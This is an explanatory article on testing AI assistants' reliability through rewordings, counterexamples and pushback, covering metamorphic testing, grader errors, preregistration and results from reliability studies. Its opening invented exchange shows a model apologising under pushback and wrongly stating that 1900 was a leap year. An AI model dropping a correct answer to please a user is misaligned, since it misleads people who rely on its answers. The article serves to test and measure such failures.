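# Testing the reliability of AI assistants with counterexamples and reworded questions

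## What these tests are and what reliability means

A chat model is a language model that answers messages in a conversation. People who use one for facts, advice or calculations need some idea of how far to trust it, and many test it by hand. They type a question, read the reply, then vary the question or argue with the reply to see how the model responds. This takes no extra software or special access. The questions are ordinary and asked honestly; attempts to get a model past its safeguards are a separate subject.

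In an invented exchange, a tester asks a model how to tell whether a year is a leap year, and it replies that leap years are divisible by four. She rewords the question, asking which years have a 29 February, and gets the same rule. When she asks for a different answer, the reply adds that years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. She then tries a difficult case, asking whether 1900 was a leap year, and the model correctly answers no. But when she objects that 1900 is divisible by four, the next reply begins with an apology and states that 1900 was a leap year.

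That exchange contains four kinds of test. A *rewording* changes a question's words but not its meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. *Asking for alternatives* means asking the model for other answers, other ways to frame the question, or exceptions to what it has just stated. A *counterintuitive question* is one whose obvious or familiar answer is wrong. The question about 1900 is an example, because the familiar rule that every year divisible by four is a leap year gives the wrong answer. The year 1900 is also a *counterexample* to that rule, meaning a single case that shows a general claim to be false. *Pushback* is a user message that disputes the model's answer, whether or not it gives a reason or another answer.

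The tester has to know the calendar to grade the question about 1900, but not to catch the failure under pushback. The model answered no and then yes, so one of the two replies is wrong. Opposite answers to two wordings of the same question also prove that one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answers are right. The first two replies in the exchange agreed, but both left out the exception.

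### How a chat model produces an answer

A chat model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If two runs of the same question draw different tokens at any step, the probabilities after that step are based on different text. The replies often differ only in phrasing, but sometimes they give different answers.

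The *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the software picks the most likely token more often. At 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek recommends 0.0 for mathematics and code, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for poetry in *The Temperature Parameter*.

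Developers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, but responses may still differ between runs. In its documentation for older models, Google Cloud says it makes a best effort to return the same response but doesn't guarantee it.

Many current models no longer offer the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets a temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Testers cannot reduce the variation in these models' answers, and can measure it only by asking the same question several times.

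Replies vary with context as well as by chance. The model computes its reply from all the text in front of it, not just the latest question. In the leap-year exchange, the reworded question came after the first answer, so the second reply may have matched the first because the model copied it. Asking the reworded question in a new conversation would have been a fairer test. Context can still affect newer models this way. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions and sometimes more sensitive to information in its context.

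Users never see some of the context. A *system prompt* is instructions that the developer places before the first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps start every conversation with one to supply recent information and encourage certain behaviours, and the company revises it from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other, unpublished versions. Users can also add standing instructions in their account settings, and may well have forgotten them by the time they run a test.

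Programmers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests from other software. The instructions that the model's developer adds in its own app may be absent there, and Anthropic states that its system prompt updates do not apply to the API. The model's name alone therefore does not identify what was tested. The *assistant*, meaning the product built on the model together with its hidden instructions and settings, can give one answer in the app while the model gives another through the API. The app and the API may also use different models. A June 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* concerns "chat-latest", a label for the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind that label, and it recommended GPT-5.5 instead to developers with products to run. Somebody who repeats a ChatGPT test a month later may be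 comparing two models without knowing it.

### Accuracy, consistency and reliability

*Accuracy* is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, usually with one wording per question. *Consistency* is giving the same answer to differently worded questions that mean the same thing. A model can easily be consistent but inaccurate. Suppose a tester asks whether 1900 was a leap year, whether February 1900 had 29 days, and how many days the year had, and the model answers yes, yes, and 366. All three answers are wrong, but they agree with each other, so a tester who checks only for consistency will pass the model.

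*Reliability* is how dependably a model answers correctly when a question is repeated, reworded or asked in circumstances that should not affect the answer. Accuracy alone does not measure it. In a made-up example, two models each answer four questions, and each question is asked in three wordings, starting with the original.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
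| Model A | right, right, right | right, right, right | wrong, wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| Model B | right, wrong, right | right, right, wrong | wrong, right, wrong | wrong, wrong, right |

Both models score two out of four on the original wordings and six out of twelve over all the wordings. But model A answers two of the questions correctly in every wording, while model B gets at least one wording of every question wrong. A user who knew which subjects A handled well could rely on it for those subjects. With B, a right answer to one wording is weak evidence that it will answer the next wording correctly.

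In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure this difference directly. They subtract the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording from the share that it answers correctly in at least one, and call the result the reliability gap. For model A, both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero. For model B, they are 0% and 100%, so the gap is 100 percentage points. A model with a small gap can still be inaccurate; model A, for example, gets half the questions wrong.

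The researchers ran 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off so that any change would come from the wording alone. Rewording the questions typically changed accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the verdict on most wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results. The models include GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, both from 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current models, but average accuracy can still hide changes on individual questions.

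The smallest model in the study by Faghih and colleagues, with 0.6 billion parameters, was stable without being correct. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, it scored 0.0% on the original wordings and averaged 0.0% across the rewordings. These scores don't show whether the model's answers stayed the same, because the study sorts factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A model that names a different wrong person each time therefore looks as stable as one that repeats the same wrong name.

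### Where the tests come from

Software engineers had trouble checking answers long before chat models existed. To test a program, an engineer runs it and compares the output with the correct one. A *test oracle* is any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Many programs have no such procedure because nobody knows the right output in advance, and this is called the *oracle problem*. When every automatic method falls short, a person has to judge the output. Someone who asks a chat model a question because she does not know the answer also has the oracle problem, and she cannot judge the output herself.

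Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way around this problem in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c, and anyone can run the program in both directions and compare the results. The lengths of the separate legs of the path must also add up to the total distance. In the example, a faulty program gives a distance of 34 from c to a, which looks plausible until the tester also runs the program from a to c and on the separate legs.

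Their method relies on an *expected relation*, a rule fixed before the test for how the answers to two related questions should compare. The answers may have to be the same, differ, or change in a stated direction. A bad program can satisfy such a rule. For example, a program that returned 34 for every journey would pass the two-way check but fail the check on the legs, which is a good reason to use more than one relation.

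*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models in a general form with CheckList, a testing method and software tool. CheckList has three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, and directional tests make a change that should shift it in a known direction. The last two types come from metamorphic testing. The researchers tried the tests on commercial systems that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the classification, and adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Google's system failed the "You are lame." test in 34.6% of cases.

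The systems did worse on negation. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of the time. BERT, a research model, failed 84.8% of these, although it had scored 91.5% on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. The benchmark score averaged over many kinds of negation, so this kind had little effect on it. A second version of BERT, which judged whether two questions were duplicates, changed its answer on 4.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two questions. This was the there-and-back check applied to sentences instead of a network.

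CheckList also reports a study in which eighteen people with experience in language processing spent two hours looking for faults in a model. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 faults worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities to test, such as negation, names and the order of events, found 5.5, and those who also had templates for generating cases found 6.2. The study was small, with six people per group, and participants rated the severity of the faults they found, although a rater who had written no tests reached nearly identical totals. The results suggest that people who improvise their tests miss many faults they would find with a simple list of abilities.

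A model that overlooks an important word can still pass every invariance test in which that word makes no difference to the answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead uses small edits that typically change the correct answer. For example, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. The paper uses such edits because benchmarks contain patterns that a model can exploit. In DROP, a reading test with many numerical questions, "2" is the most common answer to "How many...?", so a model can get some questions right without reading closely.

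Experts wrote such edits for ten datasets. On DROP the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it got every version right in only 39.0% of the sets. On film reviews the score fell less, from 93.8 to 84.2. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers took part of the test themselves on four of the datasets. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a dataset where the model had lost 15.1. Gardner and colleagues call the share of sets with every answer right "contrast consistency". This is stricter than consistency in the sense above, because every answer has to be right and most of the right answers differ. The smallest contrast set is a *matched pair*, two questions that differ in one fact that reverses the correct answer. The researchers note that the method can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model has mastered the task, because nobody can write every possible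 edit.

The 2020 scores come from systems that each did one narrow task, so they don't show what a current chat model can do. The tests are still in use, and the oracle problem has if anything grown, because a chat model's answers are open-ended, several may be acceptable, and both context and chance affect them. Terragni's group turned 36 expected relations into about 560,000 automatic tests of GPT-4 and two other models (*From Untestable to Testable*, 2026). On average, 18% of the tests failed. When the group checked 937 of the failures by hand, only around 62% turned out to be real faults. Some of the false alarms came from rewordings that had changed the meaning, and others from pairs of answers that differed but were both acceptable.

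## Setting up a test: the claim, the expected answers and the grading

### Writing the claim

The claim that a model is "good at medicine" is too broad for any set of ten questions to settle. The claim that it "gives the correct dosing interval for these ten drugs, in healthy adults" is much easier to test, because the tester knows what to ask and a single wrong interval is a counterexample.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things that nobody can check directly, such as personality. Nobody can directly check "reasoning" in a chat model either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation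 of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells them to define what they are measuring before they start and to state what they leave out, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For the ten drugs, the exclusions would include children and patients with kidney disease.

The guidance also recommends testing each skill separately. A question that gives a patient's weight in pounds and asks for a dose per kilogram tests both unit conversion and pharmacology, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was lacking.

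### Fixing the model and the conversation

The tester should record the model's name and exact version, the date, whether the questions went through the app or the API, and any settings for reasoning or web search. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) ran each of six prompts in 20 separate trials on one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same temperature and length limit throughout. Jo had also used a DeepSeek model before the experiment but did not record its version, so nobody can repeat that part exactly.

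Even a precise model label may later lead to a different model. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of this for DeepSeek R1, which they reached through a label that the company planned to retire. They therefore saved the model's identifier, the settings and the time with every reply. Their notes also reveal a mistake that would otherwise be hidden. In one part of the study, one of the 14 models had the instruction "Answer concisely." and the others had none.

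If several companies run the same model, the choice of company also matters, because their versions can differ materially in ability, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The best settings for a manual test are usually the ones the tester uses every day, since she will rely on the answers they produce.

Each trial needs a new conversation. In an app, the tester should also turn off memory and standing instructions, unless she wants to test the assistant as she has set it up.

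### Writing down the answers first

A tester who reads a fluent reply before deciding what counts as correct can easily convince herself that it passes. Scientists guard against this with *preregistration*, filing a dated plan before collecting any data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it essential for research on language models, because output is so easy to generate that a researcher can try many prompts and settings and report only the ones that worked.

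*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends that such a plan specify the prompts and settings, the rules for which replies are valid and how to read an answer from them, the scoring formula, and the choice of model. It also proposes the stricter safeguard of committing to the plan before the developer releases the model, since a prompt that pushes one model towards the wanted answer often fails to do so on another. A dated note of the plan is enough for a test run by hand.

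The correct answers should come from a source other than a chat model, and even published answer keys need checking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that selected questions where models tended to give the same answer as each other but not the published one. An automated fact-checker reviewed 998 of these questions and marked the published answer wrong in 23.8% of cases. The error rate across all the questions is probably much lower, since the audit looked only at suspicious ones.

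A faulty answer key can make a model's correct answers look wrong, but it can also hide real failures, because a tester may blame the key for every remaining error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from 15 benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

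### The three expected relations

If the tester does not know the correct answer, she can write down an expected relation between the inputs and outputs instead. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines this as a rule that whenever one relation holds between the inputs, another should hold between the outputs. The test reports a fault when the first relation holds and the second does not. The tester needs to check both, because if a rewording has changed the meaning, different answers are not evidence of a fault. This problem caused some of the false alarms in the tests by Terragni's group.

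*Same* means that the two answers should agree. For example, the testing tool *LLMORPH* (2026) adds random spaces to a question about the geological features that glaciers form, and the answer should stay the same. The wording of the answers can differ, so the tester has to decide in advance which differences matter. A reply that lists five glacial features may not conflict with one that lists six.

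*Different* means that the two answers should not agree, as with "Was 1900 a leap year?" and "Was 2000 a leap year?" It isn't enough for the questions to differ in meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues paired "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" with the same question about eating before 10pm. That was a fair test for their model, which had to judge whether two questions were duplicates, but it would be a poor test of a chat model's answers because the model could correctly answer no to both.

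*Moved in a stated direction* means that one answer should be higher or lower than the other. If a borrower repays the same loan over 20 years instead of 10, at the same interest rate and in equal monthly payments, each payment should fall and the total interest should rise. The tester can check both changes without calculating the exact amounts. For rougher estimates, she should also decide how large a change must be to count. When Ribeiro and colleagues added an insult to a tweet, they recorded a failure only if the score for positive feeling rose by more than 0.1.

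### Checking the questions with people

A question can seem clear to its author and still have two defensible answers. The best way to check is to have other people answer it. Li and colleagues did this for 141 candidate scenarios, each a choice between two everyday actions. Five people judged every version of a scenario without seeing the answer key, any model's output or one another's ratings. They could choose either action or reply "both", "depends" or "neither". Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and it met minimum scores for confidence and natural wording. Two more people compared the paired versions and confirmed that only the intended fact had changed.

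One hundred scenarios remained after screening. One rejected scenario was based on the false premise that household bleach can't be used to chlorinate a pool. Another was based on the premise that a jewellery shop would not replace a watch battery, but many do. A well-informed model could have failed these questions if they had been kept.

Other kinds of question may be discarded less often. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark, first asked five people whether each question was clear. It then had annotators review the answers to the 1,650 questions that remained, and discarded 47 for ambiguity or disagreement.

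Agreement among checkers is good evidence about what people would sensibly do, but weaker evidence about facts. Five people who know only that every fourth year is a leap year will wrongly agree that 1900 was one. For factual questions, the checkers should look up the answer, though they may still disagree. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), two people independently researched and judged 400 answers, and a third had to settle 44 disagreements.

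Two or three colleagues will catch many of the worst ambiguities in a hand test. The tester should drop or rewrite any disputed questions before running the test, because once she has seen the results, she will be tempted to drop the ones the model failed.

### How graders make mistakes

A *grader* is the person, text-matching rule or other model that decides whether an answer is correct. It can reject a correct answer (a false failure) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). If it misreads some wordings more often than others, it can also make a consistent model look sensitive to wording.

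Searching for single words does not distinguish a recommendation from a mention. Jo asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The first grader searched for the words "walk" and "drive", and classed the many replies that discussed both as ambiguous. The pass rate was 0% for every prompt. Jo then wrote 23 patterns for phrases such as "should drive", and removed the formatting marks for bold text because they stopped some patterns from matching. With the new grader, pass rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the prompt.

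A common rule for grading short factual answers is *exact match*, which requires the reply to match an answer in the key, apart from details such as capital letters. Feng and colleagues compared this rule with human judgements of 141 answers. It accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, often because the model had phrased the answer differently. A looser rule, *containment*, accepts any reply that contains an answer from the key. It rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

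Containment wrongly gives credit when a reply names the correct answer but rejects it. In an example from *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), it credits "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer is Edward Hopper. Tran took 139 questions that the model Mistral-7B had twice answered wrongly, told it the correct answer, and counted how often it adopted that answer. Graded by containment, the model adopted the answer 72% of the time when the message simply stated it and 71% when the message presented it as a retrieved note. When another model read the replies in full, the figures fell to 55% and 25%, a large difference between the two messages that containment did not show.

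A model used as a grader can read a whole reply, but it makes other mistakes. If it sees only the answer key, it tends to reject correct answers that the key leaves out. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that a key had marked wrong but people had judged correct. Model graders with only the key gave these answers average scores of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With facts retrieved from outside sources, they gave average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

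Model graders can also ignore the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones and told the graders to follow the key anyway. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer graders may largely avoid this problem. The problem could still matter if the correct answer has changed since the developer trained the grader.

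Conflicting instructions can also make model graders inconsistent. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested model graders on two computer science exams. When an instructor's edit conflicted with the marking scheme, the scores stopped following the scheme but the written comments still followed it, so someone checking only the comments would have missed the problem.

### An audit of one grader

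Li and colleagues measured how much a grader's instructions can distort the results. They used 480 answers from a benchmark that asks each question in two versions, one with a hidden constraint and one without. The models had to put their choice, A or B, on the first line so that a simple program could read it reliably. The sample had 12 answers from each of ten models in each of four conditions. The constraint applied in all but the fourth condition, where a small edit removed it and so reversed the correct choice.

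GPT-5.4 then graded every answer twice, using different instructions each time. One set contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. The other included notes on the scenario, which stated the constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and identified the tempting shortcut. The notes described the version with the constraint, but the grader also received them for the version without it. The table shows how often the grader's verdict matched the known choice.

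| Condition | Grader without the notes | Grader told the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint applies | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Constraint applies and the question states it | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Constraint applies and the question has an irrelevant detail | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Constraint removed | 120 of 120 | 25 of 120 |
| All answers | 480 of 480 | 385 of 480 |

In the last condition, 96 of the 120 answers were correct, but the grader with the notes marked 95 of those 96 wrong. It was right about only 25 answers, the one correct answer it accepted and the 24 wrong answers it rejected. Its grades implied that the models' accuracy was below 1%, when it was actually 80%. The grader was right about 80% of all 480 answers, which might have seemed acceptable to someone who did not look at each condition separately.

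The perfect score without the notes came from an easy task, since the grader only had to compare a stated choice with the correct one. Free-form replies are harder to grade. On 300 free-form replies to a related set of questions, two people agreed with a different model grader 89.7% of the time on average. They agreed with it least on questions without the constraint, even though its instructions said the constraint was gone.

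A model grader should receive only information that is true of the version it is grading, and a person should check some of its verdicts in every condition. In a small hand test, the tester can read every reply herself. Asking the model to end with a fixed line, such as "Answer: yes", makes this quicker, though Li and colleagues note that a forced choice shows less of a model's behaviour than open-ended advice does.

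### A test record to copy

The test, model and results in the record below are invented. The tester filled in every row above "Results" before she saw any replies.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model correctly answers whether 1900 and 2000 were leap years in the Gregorian calendar. |
| Not covered | Other years and calendars; explaining the rule; keeping to the answer under pushback. |
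| Model and date | "Example-model-2026-11-03", through the developer's API, on 5 December 2026. |
| Settings | Default reasoning; no web search; no system prompt. |
| Conversation | A new one for every trial. |
| Questions | Q1: "In the Gregorian calendar, was 1900 a leap year?" Q2: "In the Gregorian calendar, did February 1900 have 29 days?" Q3: "In the Gregorian calendar, was 2000 a leap year?" Each adds: "End with a line saying Answer: yes or Answer: no." |
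| Correct answers | Q1 no, Q2 no, Q3 yes. Source: a printed calendar rule. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if 400 divides them. |
| Expected relations | Q1 and Q2: same. Q1 and Q3: different. |
| Check with people | Three people looked up the answers separately. The first draft did not name a calendar, and one person pointed out that 1900 was a leap year in Russia, which still used the Julian calendar. The tester added "Gregorian", and all three then agreed. |
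| Trials | Five per question, 15 in total. |
| Grading rule | Grade the last line only. If it is missing or gives both answers, count the reply as unclear and report it separately. |
| Score | Correct replies out of 15, and the number of questions with all five replies correct. |
| Results | Q1: 5 of 5. Q2: 4 of 5. Q3: 5 of 5. Total: 14 of 15, with two of the three questions correct every time. None unclear. |
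| Check of the grading | The tester read all 15 replies. The one failure explained that February 1900 had 28 days, then ended "Answer: yes". It remains a failure under the rule. |
| Changes after the start | None. |
| Conclusion | The claim is false as written: the model gave one wrong answer about 1900. |

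## Rewording the question

In the invented test record above, the model was right five times out of five when asked whether 1900 was a leap year, but only four times out of five when asked whether February 1900 had 29 days. The second wording may be harder for the model, or the one miss may be chance. A tester first has to establish that the two questions are equivalent, and then has to determine whether the wording or chance explains the miss.

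### Writing and checking the rewordings

The tester should write more rewordings than she needs, because some will fail the checks. She can change the order of the clauses, the vocabulary, the type of sentence or the tone. Another model can write the candidates, provided that a person checks them. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write theirs, with a cue for each version, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. (Letting the model under test reword the question for itself is a way of getting better answers out of it, not a test of this kind.)

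The first step is to remove near-copies of the original question, because they add little to it. Faghih and colleagues kept a candidate rewording only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter question.

The tester should next check that each reworded question keeps the original meaning. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) asked a checking model whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone, and human checkers can use the same question. A version that drops a unit or a condition fails. The tester should also reject a version that adds a hint or an argument, because the assistant may respond to the addition instead of the wording.

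The table applies these checks to five candidates for "In the Gregorian calendar, was 1900 a leap year?"

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was 1900 a leap year in the Gregorian calendar? | Reject | It has the same nine words in a different order. |
| Under the Gregorian calendar, did 1900 contain 366 days? | Keep | It shares four of its nine words with the original, and the answer is still no. |
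| Did the Gregorian calendar give the year 1900 an extra day? | Keep | The answer is still no. |
| Was there a 29 February in 1900? | Reject | It leaves out the calendar, and Russia did have that date. |
| Given that 1900 is divisible by four, did it have 366 days in the Gregorian calendar? | Reject | It adds an argument for the wrong answer. |

Any instruction about the form of the reply, such as ending with "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no", should stay identical in every version. If it changes along with the question, the tester cannot tell which change affected the answer.

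### Separating wording from chance

The tester should ask each version in a new conversation, and should ask every version, including the original, the same number of times. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that a change in a model's output means little without something to compare it with. For a rewording test, the natural comparison is repeats of the unchanged question. For a test that changes a fact, the paper instead recommends comparing against a neutral rewording that alters about as many words, which works like a placebo in a drug trial.

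In the invented record, each question has five replies, which make ten pairs, or 20 pairs for the two questions. All the replies to the first question agree. The one wrong reply to the second question disagrees with the other four, so 4 of the 20 same-wording pairs disagree, or 20%. Pairing each reply to the first question with each reply to the second gives 25 pairs, of which 5 disagree, also 20%. Because the two rates are equal, the record gives no sign that the wording mattered. If the model had missed the second question four times out of five, the same-wording rate would still be 20%, but the rate across wordings would be 80%.

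In October, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed up their July study with a larger version of this comparison in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They asked four models up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and repeating each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, replies to different wordings differed in correctness more often than replies to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, two replies from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for its replies to differ.

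Even with random sampling turned off, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. If 3% of answers switch between correct and incorrect when a tester rewords the questions, the switches may therefore be due to chance alone.

The October study also compared asking a question five times in one wording with asking it once in each of five wordings. Using five wordings was more likely to produce at least one correct answer, by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, but less likely to produce five correct answers, by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Someone who only repeats the original wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the model is for people who phrase the question differently.

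### Seven measures, worked on three questions

The July study by Faghih and colleagues uses several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester asks three questions, each in four wordings including the original.

| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
| Question 2 | wrong | right | right | right | 3 of 4 |
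| Question 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 |

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions right in the original wording | 2/3 |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings right for each question, averaged over the questions | (1 + 3/4 + 1/4) ÷ 3 = 2/3 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Share of questions for which "right" is the most common verdict | 2/3 |
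| Any-wording accuracy | Share of questions right in at least one wording | 3/3 = 1 |
| Every-wording accuracy | Share of questions right in all wordings | 1/3 |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original verdict differs from the most common one | 2/3 |
| Conflicting sets | Share of questions with at least two different verdicts | 2/3 |

The first three measures agree because the errors cancel out. The original wording makes the model look worse than it usually is on question 2 and better on question 3. A tester who used only the original wordings would conclude that the model can answer question 3 but not question 2, while the other wordings suggest the opposite.

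With an even number of wordings, a question can also tie, so the tester needs a rule for ties before she starts.

Any-wording and every-wording accuracy depend heavily on how many wordings the tester tries. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the reasonable wordings of a question, and the tester draws wordings at random. The chance that the model answers all of them correctly is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of wordings, which is 66% with four wordings and 12% with twenty. If the model correctly answers 10% of the wordings instead, the chance of at least one correct answer rises from 34% with four wordings to 88% with twenty. A report of either measure should always give the number of wordings.

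Which measure matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer who can test each answer can reword the question and retry until one works, so any-wording accuracy better reflects her experience. Every-wording accuracy is the safer guide for someone who will act on the first reply without checking it.

### How often verdicts change

The July study sampled between 152 and 1,129 questions from each of four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. The largest change in average accuracy was 7.3 points. The highest mismatch and conflict rates, the 23% and 47% reported earlier, both come from small models. The figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, show how much model size matters.

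| GSM8K, % | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | Conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7 | 58.3 | 60.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.8 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 13.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2 | 88.9 | 92.4 | 4.1 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |

Some of the conflicts on factual questions are also milder than a switch between right and wrong. Because the study grades unanswered questions separately, a set counts as conflicting if the model answers wrongly in one wording and declines to answer in another. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting verdicts on 47.2% of SimpleQA questions but averaged only 0.9% correct, so most of those conflicts must have been between wrong answers and no answer. The October study counts only right and wrong answers. For the median model, it still found sets with both on 55% of questions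 on TruthfulQA, 37% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and 20% to 24% on the two mathematics benchmarks.

Faulty rewordings account for part of the July result. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K rewordings agreed with the automatic filter 92.4% of the time. Each question had about eight rewordings, so if the other 7.6% were faulty and spread at random, nearly half of the questions would have had at least one faulty version. One faulty version is enough to create a conflict or lower every-wording accuracy, but it rarely changes a majority vote. That may be why GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points while its majority-vote accuracy hardly moved.

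Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5's approval, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-Mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Better rewordings therefore removed between a third and a half of these models' mismatches, and chance could explain some of the few that remained. The rate for Qwen-3 0.6B, the weakest model, rose slightly from 17.7% to 18.8%, so poor rewordings were evidently not the cause of its instability.

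In the July study, larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. But in the October study, the effect of reasoning depended on the benchmark. Turning it on raised every-wording accuracy on GSM8K for all six sizes of Qwen-3 tested. On MMLU, it lowered every-wording accuracy by an average of 10.9 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, so testers can't assume that a reasoning mode makes a model less sensitive to wording on every subject.

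### What loose rewordings do to the numbers

Thakur and colleagues report much larger effects. They tested eight openly available models on three benchmarks, using an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. On GSM8K, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original wordings, 38.2% when it had to answer every version of a problem correctly, and 99.2% when one correct answer was enough.

The number of versions explains part of this range, and loose rewording probably explains much of the rest. Some problems were retold for a chef or a detective, and others were rewritten as computer code. The list of changes also includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which are hard to make without changing the meaning. A model checked every version, but no person did, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

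Rewording a problem may remove information needed to answer it. In one example from the study, the original problem gives the thicknesses of four books, some directly and some by comparison, and asks for the total. The most damaging type of rewording turns a problem into a series of smaller questions, and here one of them asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, which the original had stated. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information, and the study counts this as a failure. The published example is abridged, but if the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right.

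This type of rewording made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 11.7% for adding blank space. The gap suggests that a tester can produce almost any level of measured sensitivity by choosing how far the rewording departs from the original question.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose more right answers than they gain when questions are reworded. But a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points, so most of the change has to be downwards. On GSM8K, their own results show the opposite pattern, with a range between the every-wording and any-wording scores of 61 points for Phi-4 and 88 for the much weaker Mistral-7B.

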